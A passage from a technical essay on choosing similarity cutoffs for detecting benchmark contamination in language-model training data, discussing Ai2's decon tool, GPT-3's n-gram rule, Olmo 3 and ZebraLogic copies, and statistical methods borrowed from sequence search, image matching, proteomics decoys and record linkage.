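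Ettinger and colleagues added the separate parts after an early version handled DROP badly, because DROP's questions are short and depend on a long passage. That version also failed to remove SQuAD items because of an error in preparing the data.

### The length rule

Decon also has a rule that makes the required question overlap depend on length. Ettinger and colleagues give its purpose as "Less informative short texts require stronger matches." With the default settings of 20 and 50, the required overlap for a text of length $L$ would be

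$$R(L) = \begin{cases} 1 & L \le 20 \\ 1 - 0.2\,\dfrac{L-20}{30} & 20 < L < 50 \\ 0.8 & L \ge 50. \end{cases}$$

The next table applies this to copies with one word changed near the middle, assuming that all runs have equal weight and measuring length in words.

| Words in the question | Runs of five | Required overlap | Overlap after one change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.17 | rejected |
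| 20 | 16 | 1.00 | 0.69 | rejected |
| 35 | 31 | 0.90 | 0.84 | rejected |
| 50 | 46 | 0.80 | 0.89 | accepted |
| 100 | 96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | accepted |

The rule requires a ten-word question to match exactly, and it accepts a single change in the middle of a question only if the question has at least 41 words. A 100-word problem can have three well-spaced changes, which leave 81 of its 96 five-word runs, but a fourth leaves 76 and brings the overlap just below 0.8.

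Decon's rule gives shorter texts a higher cutoff, whereas the q-gram lemma gives them a lower one. The lemma protects recall because its cutoff is based on how low a true copy can score. Decon's cutoff is based on how high an unrelated text can score, which protects precision. For short questions, true copies can score very low and unrelated texts very high, so any cutoff on overlap alone must either miss copies, as decon's does, or accept false matches.

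The formula that Ettinger and colleagues print, however, does something else. It multiplies the overlap by a factor that falls from 1 to 0.8 as the text gets longer:

$$O' = O \times R(L).$$

A fixed cutoff of 0.8 is stricter for long texts. A 20-word question with its last word changed keeps 15 of 16 runs and scores 0.94, so it passes. A 100-word problem with one word changed in the middle scores $0.95 \times 0.8 = 0.76$ and fails. An exact copy of that problem scores only 0.8, so no copy of a long question without an answer or passage could pass at the 0.85 cutoff that the *K2-Horizon* developers used with decon.

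The printed formula is almost certainly a mistake, and the required overlap is meant to decrease with length. The setting names `perfect_match_decay_start` and `perfect_match_decay_end` fit a requirement that starts at a perfect match and then loosens. Ettinger and colleagues also describe a penalty that lowers the final score for shorter texts but exempts perfect matches. A multiplier that rose from 0.8 to 1 with length and exempted perfect matches would give nearly the same cutoffs as $R(L)$.

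This is an inference about the code. In the README, Ai2 describes a single adjustable score threshold but not the length rule. A user can test the inference by planting a 100-word question with one word changed and no answer or passage. At a threshold of 0.8, decon should flag the question if the requirement relaxes and miss it if the printed formula applies.

### GPT-3's choice of n

In 2020, OpenAI used a simpler adjustment for length when it checked GPT-3 for contamination. For each benchmark, it set the length of a matching run to the fifth percentile of item lengths, so about 95% of items were at least that long. The minimum was 8 words, to avoid chance matches, and the maximum was 13, to limit computation.

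Under the GPT-3 rule, if the fifth percentile of item length is ten words, an item needs a matching run of ten words. That is the whole text of a ten-word question, so changing one word is enough to hide a copy. In a benchmark of 100-word problems, the required run is capped at 13 words, or 13% of the problem. The required share therefore falls with length much further than in decon, which never accepts less than 80% of a question on its overlap alone. As a result, the GPT-3 rule can flag a long item because of one quotation or standard instruction.

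OpenAI chose one value for each benchmark, so the cutoff still treats short and long questions in a benchmark unevenly. If the value is nine, a nine-word question must match completely, but a 200-word question needs only nine matching words. Decon computes the requirement separately for each item.

### What decon removed from Olmo 3's data

Ettinger and colleagues found many benchmark items in datasets such as Flan and Nemotron. Some datasets contained complete validation or test splits, often with standard text inserted between the fields of each item. Decon's tolerance for gaps helps with these copies, since the question and answer may be intact but no longer adjacent.

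Ettinger and colleagues tested how much the removed text mattered by training one model on the cleaned midtraining data and another on the original data, with 100 billion tokens each. Cleaning lowered scores substantially on DROP, SQuAD and the mathematics benchmark Minerva. It had also removed training splits, including over 60,000 DROP examples, so some of the loss may come from having less practice with the format. The result therefore doesn't prove that the higher scores came from memorised test questions. On GSM8K, the model trained on cleaned data did better, although the original data contained the whole benchmark. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

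These results show that decon finds many real copies, but they don't measure its recall or precision. When Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the full Olmo 3 procedure and applied it to their confirmed duplicates, it removed 5.83% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.10% of the MBPP pairs, slightly less than the GPT-3 rule on CodeForces and the same on MBPP. Neither rarity weights nor a length rule can help when a copy shares almost no n-grams with the original. The test is somewhat unfair to decon because Ai2 had already used it to remove MBPP items from the midtraining data, so the easiest copies there were gone.

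Ettinger and colleagues set the score threshold by reading many matches and balancing the errors they saw. Decon makes this fairly easy because its results are the same on every run, and its reports let a reader inspect individual matches, filter them by benchmark and score, and compare two runs. But Ettinger and colleagues report no experiment that supports 11 misses rather than 8, lengths of 20 and 50, or a weight of 0.75 for the question. Someone with different benchmarks has no particular reason to expect the same constants to work, and Ai2 recommends trying other settings.

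### The ZebraLogic copies

Exact copies can also survive cleaning for reasons unrelated to the cutoff. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in the data for reinforcement learning, the last stage of Olmo 3 Instruct's training. Among puzzles on grids of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. They checked only the ten closest matches for each puzzle, so the true figures may be higher.

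The model's score on ZebraLogic rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during this stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think training on the test puzzles probably caused the increase. The rise from 18% to 28.4% in an earlier stage needs another explanation, because they found no copies of the puzzles in that stage's data.

The Olmo team has since fixed the error. Spiesberger and colleagues don't report how it happened. A verbatim copy of a long puzzle is about the easiest match to find, so a badly chosen cutoff probably wasn't the cause. Ettinger and colleagues describe using decon on the midtraining and long-context data, but these copies were in a post-training dataset. They also list ZebraLogic only among the benchmarks for the finished models, not those for the base models. Perhaps the search of the post-training data left out the benchmark or the dataset, but this is a guess. Planting an exact copy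 of an item from every reported benchmark in every training dataset would reveal either omission.

### The same rules for every corpus

Decon adapts its requirements to each item but not to the corpus. It calculates the rarity weights while building the index, before it reads any training text, so it treats an n-gram as rare if few *benchmark items* contain it. If only one item quotes the opening of a famous speech, the n-grams in that quotation get the highest possible weight, even though thousands of web pages contain them. Also counting n-grams in a sample of the corpus would correct this without much extra work.

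The length rule also doesn't adjust for corpus size. A 30-token question needs an overlap of 0.93 whether the corpus has five million documents or five billion, although unrelated text has a thousand times as many chances to reach that score in the larger corpus.

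## Cutoffs set from the scores of unrelated text

A searcher can adapt the cutoff to both the item and the corpus by measuring the background distribution, the similarity scores between a benchmark item and passages that are not copies of it. The searcher can then predict how many unrelated passages will score above any cutoff and choose one that lets through a tolerable number.

### Counting chance matches

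Let $N$ be the number of passages in the corpus and $S(t)$ the share of unrelated passages that score above $t$ against a particular item. The expected number of chance matches for that item is

$$E(t) = N \cdot S(t).$$

If one unrelated passage in ten million scores above 0.7, a corpus of a billion passages should produce 100 chance matches above 0.7. To set the cutoff $t$, the searcher first chooses $E$, the expected number of chance matches, and then finds the value of $t$ that gives it.

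The cutoff is hard to measure directly because $S(t)$ has to be tiny. To allow one chance match in a billion passages, the searcher needs a cutoff that only one unrelated passage in a billion exceeds, and a sample of a million passages will almost certainly contain no score that high. The searcher therefore measures $S(t)$ over the range of scores in the sample and extrapolates to higher scores.

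The simplest extrapolation assumes an exponential tail. Choose a fairly high score $u$ and let $p$ be the share of unrelated passages above it. Above $u$, the share falls by the same factor with each equal step in score:

$$S(t) = p\,e^{-(t-u)/\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the average amount by which the passages above $u$ exceed it, so it is easy to estimate from a sample. Substituting this into the formula for $E(t)$ and solving for $t$ gives

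$$t = u + \sigma \ln\frac{Np}{E}.$$

In a hypothetical corpus of a billion unrelated passages, one in 10,000, or about 100,000, score above $u = 0.55$, with $\sigma = 0.02$. If the searcher tolerates 100 chance candidates, the cutoff is $0.55 + 0.02 \times \ln(100{,}000/100) = 0.69$. Tolerating only one raises it to 0.78. A corpus ten times larger adds $0.02 \times \ln 10 = 0.046$ to either cutoff.

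A second item might have the same $u$ and $p$ but $\sigma = 0.03$, perhaps because its topic is common on the web. It would need a cutoff of 0.90 to let through only one chance match. A cutoff of 0.78 would let through about 47.

The number of chance matches to allow depends on what happens to them next. At 100 per item, a benchmark of 1,000 items produces 100,000 chance matches, which Claude Haiku 5.5 could judge for about $5.50. If a program deletes every match without further checks, the searcher might allow only 0.01 chance matches per item, which gives a cutoff of 0.87 for the first item.

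These cutoffs don't take account of how high copies score. A paraphrase of the first item that scores 0.66 falls below all of them, and keeping it would mean accepting about 400 chance candidates. Olsen and colleagues instead based their score on what a genuinely shared passage should produce.

### E-values in sequence search

Biologists have long used this calculation to search databases of proteins and DNA. Their best-known program, BLAST, looks for stretches of two sequences that align with a high score. It reports an E-value for each alignment, the number of alignments at least as good that chance alone should produce. For sequences of lengths $m$ and $n$, *Pairwise statistical significance of local sequence alignment using multiple parameter sets* gives the formula as

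$$E = K m n\, e^{-\lambda S},$$

where $S$ is now the alignment score and $K$ and $\lambda$ are constants. This is the exponential tail again, with $\lambda$ in the place of $1/\sigma$. The underlying theory is called Karlin–Altschul statistics.

NCBI's *The Statistics of Sequence Similarity Scores*, a guide from the US centre that runs BLAST, explains why the formula makes sense. Doubling the length of either sequence doubles the opportunities for a chance match. Reaching twice the score is like reaching the original score twice in a row, so the expected number falls exponentially. The number of chance matches follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of at least one is

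$$P = 1 - e^{-E}.$$

If chance should produce three matches, the probability of seeing at least one is 95%.

To estimate the number of chance matches in a whole database, BLAST can multiply by the number of sequences or treat the database as one long sequence and use its total length. NCBI considers only the second method defensible for DNA, because the length of a DNA record is largely arbitrary. The length of a passage cut from a web page is largely arbitrary too. If a program cuts a corpus into passages that overlap by half, $N$ doubles without any new text, and each chance match may appear twice.

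The theory also gives the slope of the tail, but only under strict conditions. Biologists can calculate $K$ and $\lambda$ from the scoring rules and letter frequencies if the alignments have no gaps and a random pair of letters scores below zero on average. Without a negative average, long alignments score highly whether or not the sequences are related. No complete theory covers alignments with gaps, so researchers estimate the constants by comparing random sequences. A cosine between embeddings is not a sum of letter scores, so a benchmark searcher has to measure $\sigma$.

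Measuring it once may not be enough. *A Probabilistic Model of Local Sequence Alignment That Simplifies Statistical Significance Estimation* (Eddy, 2008) reported the slopes ($\lambda$) that an earlier program had fitted for 9,318 models of protein families. They ranged from 0.517 to 1.337, although biologists usually want $\lambda$ to within 3%. Eddy changed the scoring so that $\lambda$ should always be $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and simulations supported this. Text similarity has no such redesign, and small errors matter. In the example with a billion passages, if $\sigma$ is really 0.025 instead of 0.02, the cutoff of 0.78 lets through ten chance matches instead of one.

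### The shape of the tail

An exponential tail is one member of a larger family, the generalised Pareto distribution, which adds a shape parameter $\xi$:

$$S(t) = p\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{t-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad t = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{Np}{E}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right].$$

As $\xi$ approaches 0, both formulas turn into the exponential ones. A positive $\xi$ gives a heavier tail, which makes very high scores more likely, while a negative $\xi$ gives a tail that stops at $u + \sigma/|\xi|$.

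This family is justified by a theorem from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large values. For a wide range of distributions, the part above a sufficiently high $u$ is close to a generalised Pareto distribution, whatever the rest looks like. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) relies on this to estimate the probability of unusual observations even when its model of ordinary ones is poor. Similarly, someone searching for benchmark items doesn't need to model the scores of typical passages.

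Cosine similarity, Jaccard similarity and containment can't exceed 1, but an exponential tail has no upper limit. With $\sigma = 0.05$ and the other numbers as before, the exponential formula gives a cutoff of 1.13 for one chance match, which would exclude even an exact copy. Setting $\xi = -\sigma/(1-u)$ makes the tail end at 1 and lowers the cutoff to 0.87. The next table uses $\sigma = 0.02$ again and compares three shapes.

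| Shape of the tail | $\xi$ | Cutoff for 100 chance matches | Cutoff for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at 1 | −0.044 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Exponential | 0 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Heavier | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Choosing among these rows takes a lot of data. With $m$ sampled scores above $u$, the standard error of $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{m}$. A sample of a million passages has about 100 scores above 0.55, so the standard error is 0.1, which is too large to tell any of the three shapes apart. Even ten million passages would barely be enough to distinguish the first two. Allowing 100 chance matches instead of one makes a wrong guess about the shape matter less, because the cutoffs for the three shapes are then much closer together.

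Insurers face a similar limit, because a policy caps their loss. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) notes that such a cap may show up only as a bend among the few largest claims, and describes a statistical test for it. For a tail cut off sharply at a fixed cap, $\xi$ is −1, far below the −0.044 in the table. Losses can be common right up to the cap, whereas unrelated passages should become very rare well before a similarity of 1. The limit at 1 therefore doesn't by itself determine the shape of the tail at 0.7 or 0.8.

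### Fitting the tail to the nearest results

Instead of sampling passages at random, a searcher can fit the tail to the highest scores from the search itself. Bahri, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Surprise*, do this to decide how many results a search engine should return. Their method handles each query separately:

1. Retrieve the closest results, 200 in most of the experiments, and assume that most of them are irrelevant.
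2. Remove the highest scores one at a time for as long as this improves the fit of a generalised Pareto distribution, since these may be true matches.
3. Remove the lowest scores in the same way, which sets $u$.
4. Fit the distribution to the scores that remain and calculate, for every result above $u$, the probability $q$ that an irrelevant result above $u$ would score at least as high.

The "surprise" of a result is $-\ln q$, so a surprise of 4.6 means a probability of 0.01. That probability applies only to results scoring above $u$, not to the whole corpus. If 150 scores remain in the fit, about $150 \times 0.01 = 1.5$ of them are expected to reach a surprise of 4.6 by chance. The method needs no separate correction for corpus size, because a larger corpus fills the list with higher-scoring irrelevant results, which raises $u$.

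One of the experiments resembles a contamination search. Bahri and colleagues cut news stories in half and used 1,003 first halves as queries against an index that contained the second half for 502 of them. A method succeeded if it returned the match when there was one and nothing when there wasn't. Their method succeeded on 61% of queries, compared with 57% for a rule that learned from the labelled results of similar queries and 50% for returning a fixed number of results. A contamination audit that was wrong about four items in ten would still be of little use. Bahri and colleagues also tuned the limit on surprise by trying values from 0 to 8, so the result doesn't show how well a cutoff calculated from $E$ alone would perform.

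On another task, finding news articles by the same author, the method did worse on one of the two measures than returning nothing would have. Bahri and colleagues suggest that returning nothing was the best choice for many queries, which would have required a very high limit.

Their fit also excludes tails that end at a maximum score, because the true matches removed in step 2 may score higher than anything left in the fit. For a similarity that can't exceed 1, this can make the tail too heavy and the cutoff too high. Someone searching for benchmark items could instead allow tails that end at 1 or above.

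### Chance matches between images

Researchers in computer vision set thresholds by the same principle, which they call *a contrario* detection. *Efficient Evaluation of the Number of False Alarm Criterion* (2018) defines a pattern's number of false alarms as the number of random patterns at least as significant as it that are expected in the whole search. The standard threshold is 1 for every task. *A Statistical Approach to the Matching of Local Features* describes thresholds that adapt to the complexity of each query and to the size and diversity of the database. The method can also handle queries with no match, and an uncontaminated benchmark item normally has none.

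Sabater, Almansa and Morel (2011), in *Meaningful Matches in Stereovision*, show how much the background model matters. They match small blocks between two photographs of the same scene, which takes about ten million tests. Treating every pixel as an independent random draw produces many false matches, because neighbouring pixels in real photographs tend to look alike, and two unrelated blocks therefore resemble each other far more often than this model predicts. Sabater and colleagues instead learn the background model from the image itself. A text model that treated words as independent would also underestimate how often unrelated passages resemble each other. For example, the phrase "what is the sum of the" is much more common than the frequencies of its six words imply.

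A better background doesn't solve the problem of repeated patterns. If a building has a row of identical windows, a block from one window matches the others perfectly, and the match is not due to chance. Sabater and colleagues use a separate rule to reject blocks that resemble other parts of the same image. For a question built from a template, the equivalent check would be whether the passage is more similar to the question than other questions from that template are.

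*Robust copy-move forgery detection by false alarms control* (2019) deals with finding parts of a photograph that someone has duplicated within it, which is an even closer parallel to finding copied questions. Two naturally similar objects are rarely identical, so a strict enough threshold can separate them from digital copies. This suggests that a cutoff set from the scores of unrelated text will work best for near-verbatim copies, because a paraphrase may differ from the original as much as an independently written question does.

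### Decoy questions

A searcher can also measure false matches directly, without a formula for the tail, by using decoys. A decoy is a benchmark-style question that is known to be absent from the corpus, for example because someone wrote it after the corpus was complete. The searcher runs equal numbers of decoys and real items through the same search. If the decoys produce 40 matches and the real items 400, about 40 of the 400 are probably false, since every decoy match is. The estimated false-discovery rate, the share of reported matches that are false, is

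$$\text{FDR} = \frac{\text{decoy matches}}{\text{real matches}} = \frac{40}{400} = 10\%.$$

With half as many decoys, the searcher doubles the number of decoy matches before dividing.

The method comes from proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, where a program identifies protein fragments by comparing measurements with a database. As *A cross-validation scheme for machine learning algorithms in shotgun proteomics* explains, researchers also search a second database of reversed or shuffled sequences that don't occur in nature. *Using the entrapment sequence method as a standard to evaluate key steps* gives the formula above for separate searches and another for a combined list of real and decoy matches:

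$$\text{FDR} = \frac{2 \times \text{decoy matches}}{\text{real matches} + \text{decoy matches}}.$$

With the same counts, this gives 18%, because it includes the decoys in the reported list. Someone searching for benchmark items would leave the decoys out of the report, so the first formula is correct.

Shuffling a question's words is a poor way to make a decoy for a text search. A filter that ignores word order gives the question and its shuffled version the same score against every passage, so the decoy would match all the real copies. If the filter depends on word order, the shuffled version matches almost nothing, and the false-discovery rate would look close to zero even if it weren't. Decoys for benchmark items need to be real questions of similar length, topic and format.

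This method depends on the decoys resembling the real items. *False discovery rate estimation using candidate peptides for each spectrum* states the assumption as "target and decoy false positives are equally likely." *OCCAM*, which presents a program for finding small genes in bacteria, tests the assumption by searching a mixed database of targets and decoys with queries that have no true match and checking whether about half of the matches are decoys. A benchmark searcher could search text from before the benchmark existed, where neither the real items nor the decoys should have copies. If the real items match twice as often as the decoys, either the decoys are too unusual or the benchmark borrows from older text.

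Decoys also give only a rough estimate of the false-discovery rate at strict cutoffs. With 40 independent decoy matches, the 95% confidence interval is about 7 to 14%. If a single decoy accounts for 30 of the 40, the estimate is much less certain.

### Calibrating on control texts

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, use control texts to decide when a language model has memorised a passage. Their score is the probability that the model continues the passage word for word, not a similarity between texts, but they face the same problem in setting a cutoff, because a high score might indicate memorisation or only a predictable passage. To tell the difference, they score comparable text that the model can't have seen in training.

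Their test assumes nothing about the shape of the tail. With $N_c$ controls and a tolerated false-positive rate of $\alpha$, it calculates

$$K = \lfloor \alpha (N_c + 1) \rfloor$$

and uses the $K$th-highest control score as the cutoff. For 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, $K$ is 5, so a passage has to beat the fifth-highest control. If controls and unseen passages come from the same source, an unseen passage has at most a 5 in 5,001 chance of doing so.

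For the model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages, this rule gave a cutoff of 0.95 for continuations of 10 tokens and 0.0000089 for continuations of 50 tokens. The two cutoffs allow the same rate of false positives, although the first is about 100,000 times the second. Short continuations are often predictable, so they count as evidence of memorisation only when their probability is close to 1.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether Llama 3.1 70B had memorised four books. They paired each with a book by the same author published after the model's training data ended. Each book's cutoff was the highest score of any 50-token stretch of the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten. The four cutoffs ranged from $10^{-27}$ to $10^{-21}$. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost nothing of Joseph Finder's *Killer Instinct*.

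The newer books contained some older text, however. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and *The Hunger Games*. A model that has memorised the poem gives those lines a very high score, which would raise the cutoff and hide real memorisation elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues therefore inspected the highest-scoring passages, used Claude to trace their sources on the web, and removed those that a person confirmed were reused.

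A few such passages can change the result considerably. Among the 5,000 Wikipedia controls, 12 contained text from before the training cutoff date. Removing them raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest level. But removing every high-scoring control would make the score cutoff too low, so each removal needs evidence of reuse. The score cutoff can also be too low if the controls are less predictable than the test passages.

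The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 5,000 controls, the lowest false-positive rate it can guarantee is 1 in 5,001. At that rate, the simplest correction for testing many passages can keep the chance of any false positive within 5% for at most 250 passages. A rate of 1 in a billion would require about a billion controls, so a tail formula is tempting despite its assumptions.

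For a benchmark search, it may be better to treat each decoy question as one control. The searcher runs 1,000 decoys against the full corpus, records the highest score for each, and uses the tenth-highest of these scores as the cutoff. About 1% of uncontaminated items should then produce at least one false match. This method accounts for the size of the corpus without extrapolation. However, it gives one cutoff for all items unless there are enough decoys to calibrate separately for each length or subject.

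### Templates, duplicates and stray copies

A random sample can miss rare passages that score high. If 100 of the billion passages use the item's template with different numbers, and all score about 0.8, a sample of a million passages has only about a 10% chance of including one. A tail fitted to a sample that misses them predicts one match above 0.78, but the search returns about 101. Passages on the same topic have a similar but more gradual effect, making the tail heavier than a random sample suggests. Decoys from the same templates and subjects would reveal both problems.

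Protein searches have a similar weakness. According to NCBI, up to a quarter of the letters in protein sequences lie in regions of very unbalanced composition. Two such regions can align with a high score almost regardless of the order of their letters, so BLAST filters these regions out before searching. The equivalent for benchmark items would be to remove standard instructions and option labels before computing similarity.

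Even an accurate E-value only rules out chance. *On universal common ancestry, sequence similarity, and phylogenetic structure* points out that a BLAST search tests only whether the similarity arose from aligning two random sequences. A benchmark item and a web page may also be alike because they quote the same source or use the same exercise format. A low E-value therefore justifies sending a pair to the verifier, but it isn't enough to conclude that one text is a copy of the other.

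Passages are not independent either, because the web contains many duplicates. If one unrelated page appears 500 times in the corpus and happens to resemble an item, that item gets 500 chance candidates. The average number of chance candidates per item can still equal $E$, but they are concentrated in a few items, so the Poisson formula no longer gives the probability that an item has at least one. Duplicates also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. Removing them first, or counting each distinct passage once, helps with both problems.

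Real copies can also distort the background. Suppose 100 scores in the sample exceed 0.55, by an average of 0.02, and a copy that scores 0.95 replaces one of them. The average excess rises to 0.024, and the cutoff for one chance match rises from 0.78 to 0.82. A random sample rarely contains a copy, but a list of the nearest passages contains them whenever they exist. Bahri and colleagues try to remove them, but their method can't do this if an item has more than 200 copies, because the whole list then consists of copies. The fitted tail would describe the copies instead of the background, and the search could miss the most contaminated items in the benchmark.

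### Testing the method on a benchmark

The evidence for these methods comes from protein databases, document search, image matching and tests of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues come closest to studying contamination, but they examine what a model can reproduce rather than what a corpus contains. Using $E(t) = N \cdot S(t)$ to choose the candidate cutoff in a search for benchmark items is a proposal by analogy, and these studies don't show how well it would work.

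A trial would be fairly simple. The searcher fits the tail for each decoy question on a random sample of passages, then searches the full corpus and compares the predicted and actual numbers of matches at several cutoffs. In the example with $\sigma = 0.02$, the exponential tail predicts 1,000 chance matches above 0.64, 100 above 0.69 and 10 above 0.73. If decoys with this tail average 100 matches above 0.69 but 60 above 0.73, the formula is accurate at the lower cutoff but predicts only a sixth of the matches at the higher one. Reading some of the matches above 0.73 would show whether they come from a template, from duplicates of one page, or from copies of a decoy that was in the corpus after all.

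## Cutoffs set from gaps, mixtures, ranks and budgets

Fitting a tail requires a large sample of unrelated text and an assumption about very high scores. Many search systems use simpler rules, which set the cutoff from the scores the search returns or fix the number of results in advance. These rules are easy to run, but most return candidates even when the corpus contains no copy.

### The largest gap

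The gap rule sorts the similarity scores from highest to lowest and cuts at the largest drop between consecutive scores. If an item's closest passages score 0.94, 0.91, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.60, the largest drop is from 0.91 to 0.63, so the rule passes the first two. Taguchi, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025) use this rule in *Efficient Context Selection for Long-Context QA* to decide how many documents a language model should read before it answers a question.

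For questions about a single fact, they typically saw a clear gap below the relevant documents. For questions that require facts from many documents, large gaps were scattered through the list. They therefore made the program keep five more documents after the gap and ignore gaps in the bottom 10% of the list, where a cutoff would keep almost everything. On questions of the second type, the program found 66 to 76% of the relevant text, whether that text made up 5% or 50% of the total. A fixed allowance of 10,000 tokens found 67% of the relevant text when it made up 5% of the total, but only 15% when it made up 50%, where the allowance had room for at most 20%. The gap rule clearly adapts to the amount of relevant text, but a contamination search that missed a quarter or more of the copies would not be very useful.

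The rule fails when an item has copies of different kinds. Suppose a verbatim copy scores 0.97, a lightly edited one 0.79 and a paraphrase 0.70, while unrelated passages score 0.63 or less. The largest gap is between the first two copies, so a cut there keeps only the verbatim one. Keeping five extra passages would recover the other two, but if there were ten altered copies, it would still miss five. *Cluster-based Adaptive Retrieval* (2025) groups the scores into clusters and penalises gaps near the top of the list, which makes an early cut less likely.

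The largest-gap rule also fails on a clean item. Scores of 0.66, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61 have their largest gap after the first passage, so the rule passes one unrelated passage. This is normal for unrelated text. If the scores have an exponential tail with an average excess of $\sigma$, the gap after the $i$th result averages $\sigma/i$. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the first three gaps average 0.02, 0.01 and 0.007. The first gap is the largest about half the time.

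A searcher can let the rule return nothing by requiring a minimum gap. In this example, the first gap exceeds 0.14 for about one clean item in 1,000. But calculating that rate requires $\sigma$, so the searcher still has to measure the tail.

### Splitting a histogram

Otsu's method comes from image processing, where it separates dark pixels from light ones. It tries every possible cutoff and chooses the one that maximises

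$$w_0\, w_1\, (m_0 - m_1)^2,$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of scores below and above the cutoff, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the average scores of the two groups. Take the scores 0.60, 0.61, 0.62, 0.62, 0.63, 0.64, 0.91 and 0.93. A cutoff between 0.64 and 0.91 gives $0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.30^2 = 0.017$, while one between 0.91 and 0.93 gives only 0.008. The method therefore separates the two high scores from the rest.

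In *A Data-Centric Perspective on the Influence of Image Data Quality*, Chen and Chung (2025) tested Otsu's method and six others as replacements for hard-coded cutoffs. They damaged 12% of the pictures in an image collection, for example by blurring or overexposing them, and scored each picture's quality with the program CleanVision. The table gives the average F1 for finding the damaged pictures.

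| Cutoff | One type of damage | Two types at once |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Li's minimum cross-entropy | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Generalised histogram thresholding | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Otsu | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mixture of two gamma distributions | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Modified valley emphasis | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Minimum error | 0.94 | 0.45 |

With one type of damage, six of the seven methods beat the hard-coded cutoffs. With two types, each affecting 6% of the pictures, five of the seven did worse. Damaged pictures then form more than one group, and a method that looks for two groups can split them in the wrong place. The minimum-error method scored 0.2143 on four of the six combinations on which it ran. That is exactly the F1 from flagging every picture when 12% are damaged:

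$$\frac{2 \times 0.12 \times 1}{0.12 + 1} = 0.2143.$$

The results for two types of damage are more relevant, because copies of benchmark items also come in several kinds with different typical scores. But even these results don't test similarity cutoffs, because Chen and Chung applied the histogram methods only to quality scores and used clustering to find near-duplicate pictures.

### Mixtures

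A mixture model treats the scores as a blend of two distributions, $g_1$ for copies and $g_0$ for all other pairs. With $\pi$ again as the share of copies, the overall distribution is

$$f(s) = \pi\, g_1(s) + (1-\pi)\, g_0(s).$$

A program usually estimates all three with the EM algorithm, which repeats two steps. It calculates each pair's probability of being a copy under the current estimates, then re-estimates $\pi$ and the two distributions, weighting each pair by that probability. The usual cutoff is the score at which a pair is equally likely to be a copy or not:

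$$\pi\, g_1(s) = (1-\pi)\, g_0(s).$$

Suppose both distributions are bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.05, centred on 0.60 for unrelated passages and 0.90 for copies. The cutoff then depends heavily on how common copies are.

| Share of copies | Cutoff | Copies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.75 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.79 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.90 | 47% |

In the last row, a pair is more likely than not to be a copy only if it scores higher than the average copy. That score may be a sensible cutoff for deleting text without further checks, but it is far too high for selecting candidates. A searcher willing to pay for 10,000 verifications to find one copy (about 55 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5) should pass any pair with at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a copy. This lowers the cutoff to 0.83 and keeps 93% of the copies. In a corpus of a billion passages, about 2,900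 unrelated ones also pass.

### Two cutoffs and a review zone

In 1969, the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter proposed a rule with two cutoffs for linking records about the same person. The rule ranks pairs of records by the ratio $g_1/g_0$, which measures how much more common a comparison result is among matches than among other pairs. It accepts pairs above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one, and leaves the rest for a person to review.

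Two error rates determine the cutoffs. The upper cutoff limits $\mu$, the share of non-matches that the rule accepts, and the lower cutoff limits $\lambda$, the share of matches that it rejects. No other rule with the same error rates sends fewer pairs to review (Sadinle, 2016, *Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage*).

With the two bell curves, allowing one false acceptance per billion unrelated passages puts the upper cutoff at 0.90, and allowing a loss of 1% of the copies puts the lower cutoff at 0.78. Among a billion passages, about 119,000 unrelated ones score between the two cutoffs. In a two-stage search, the lower cutoff is the candidate cutoff, and the verifier replaces the human reviewer. The scheme saves work only by accepting pairs above the upper cutoff without verification, and there are very few such pairs when copies are rare.

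The guarantee depends on knowing both distributions. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) says that in practice choosing the cutoffs is subjective, and that researchers review pairs by hand or compare the results of different cutoffs. Sadinle adds that the conditions for the rule's optimality don't hold when each record can match at most one other, because the rule judges every pair separately. That objection matters less here, since one question can have any number of copies.

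Filtering also changes what the error rates mean. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (Murray, 2016) points out that estimates made after a filter apply only to the pairs that passed it. A $\lambda$ of 1% therefore does not count the copies that the filter discarded. The limit on $\mu$ can be looser, because fewer unrelated pairs remain. If the filter has removed 99% of the unrelated pairs, a $\mu$ 100 times higher produces the same number of false matches.

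### Ten copies in a billion passages

Histogram and mixture methods need enough copies to affect the overall distribution of scores. For example, a billion unrelated passages might have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.08, while ten copies all score 0.90. Almost any cutoff between 0.80 and 0.90 would separate the copies nearly perfectly, since they are 7.5 standard deviations above the mean, but ten copies are too few to visibly change the distribution.

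However, the histogram shows no second peak. With bars 0.01 wide, the tallest bar contains about 50 million passages and the one at 0.90 contains ten, so the copies are too few to be visible at the same scale.

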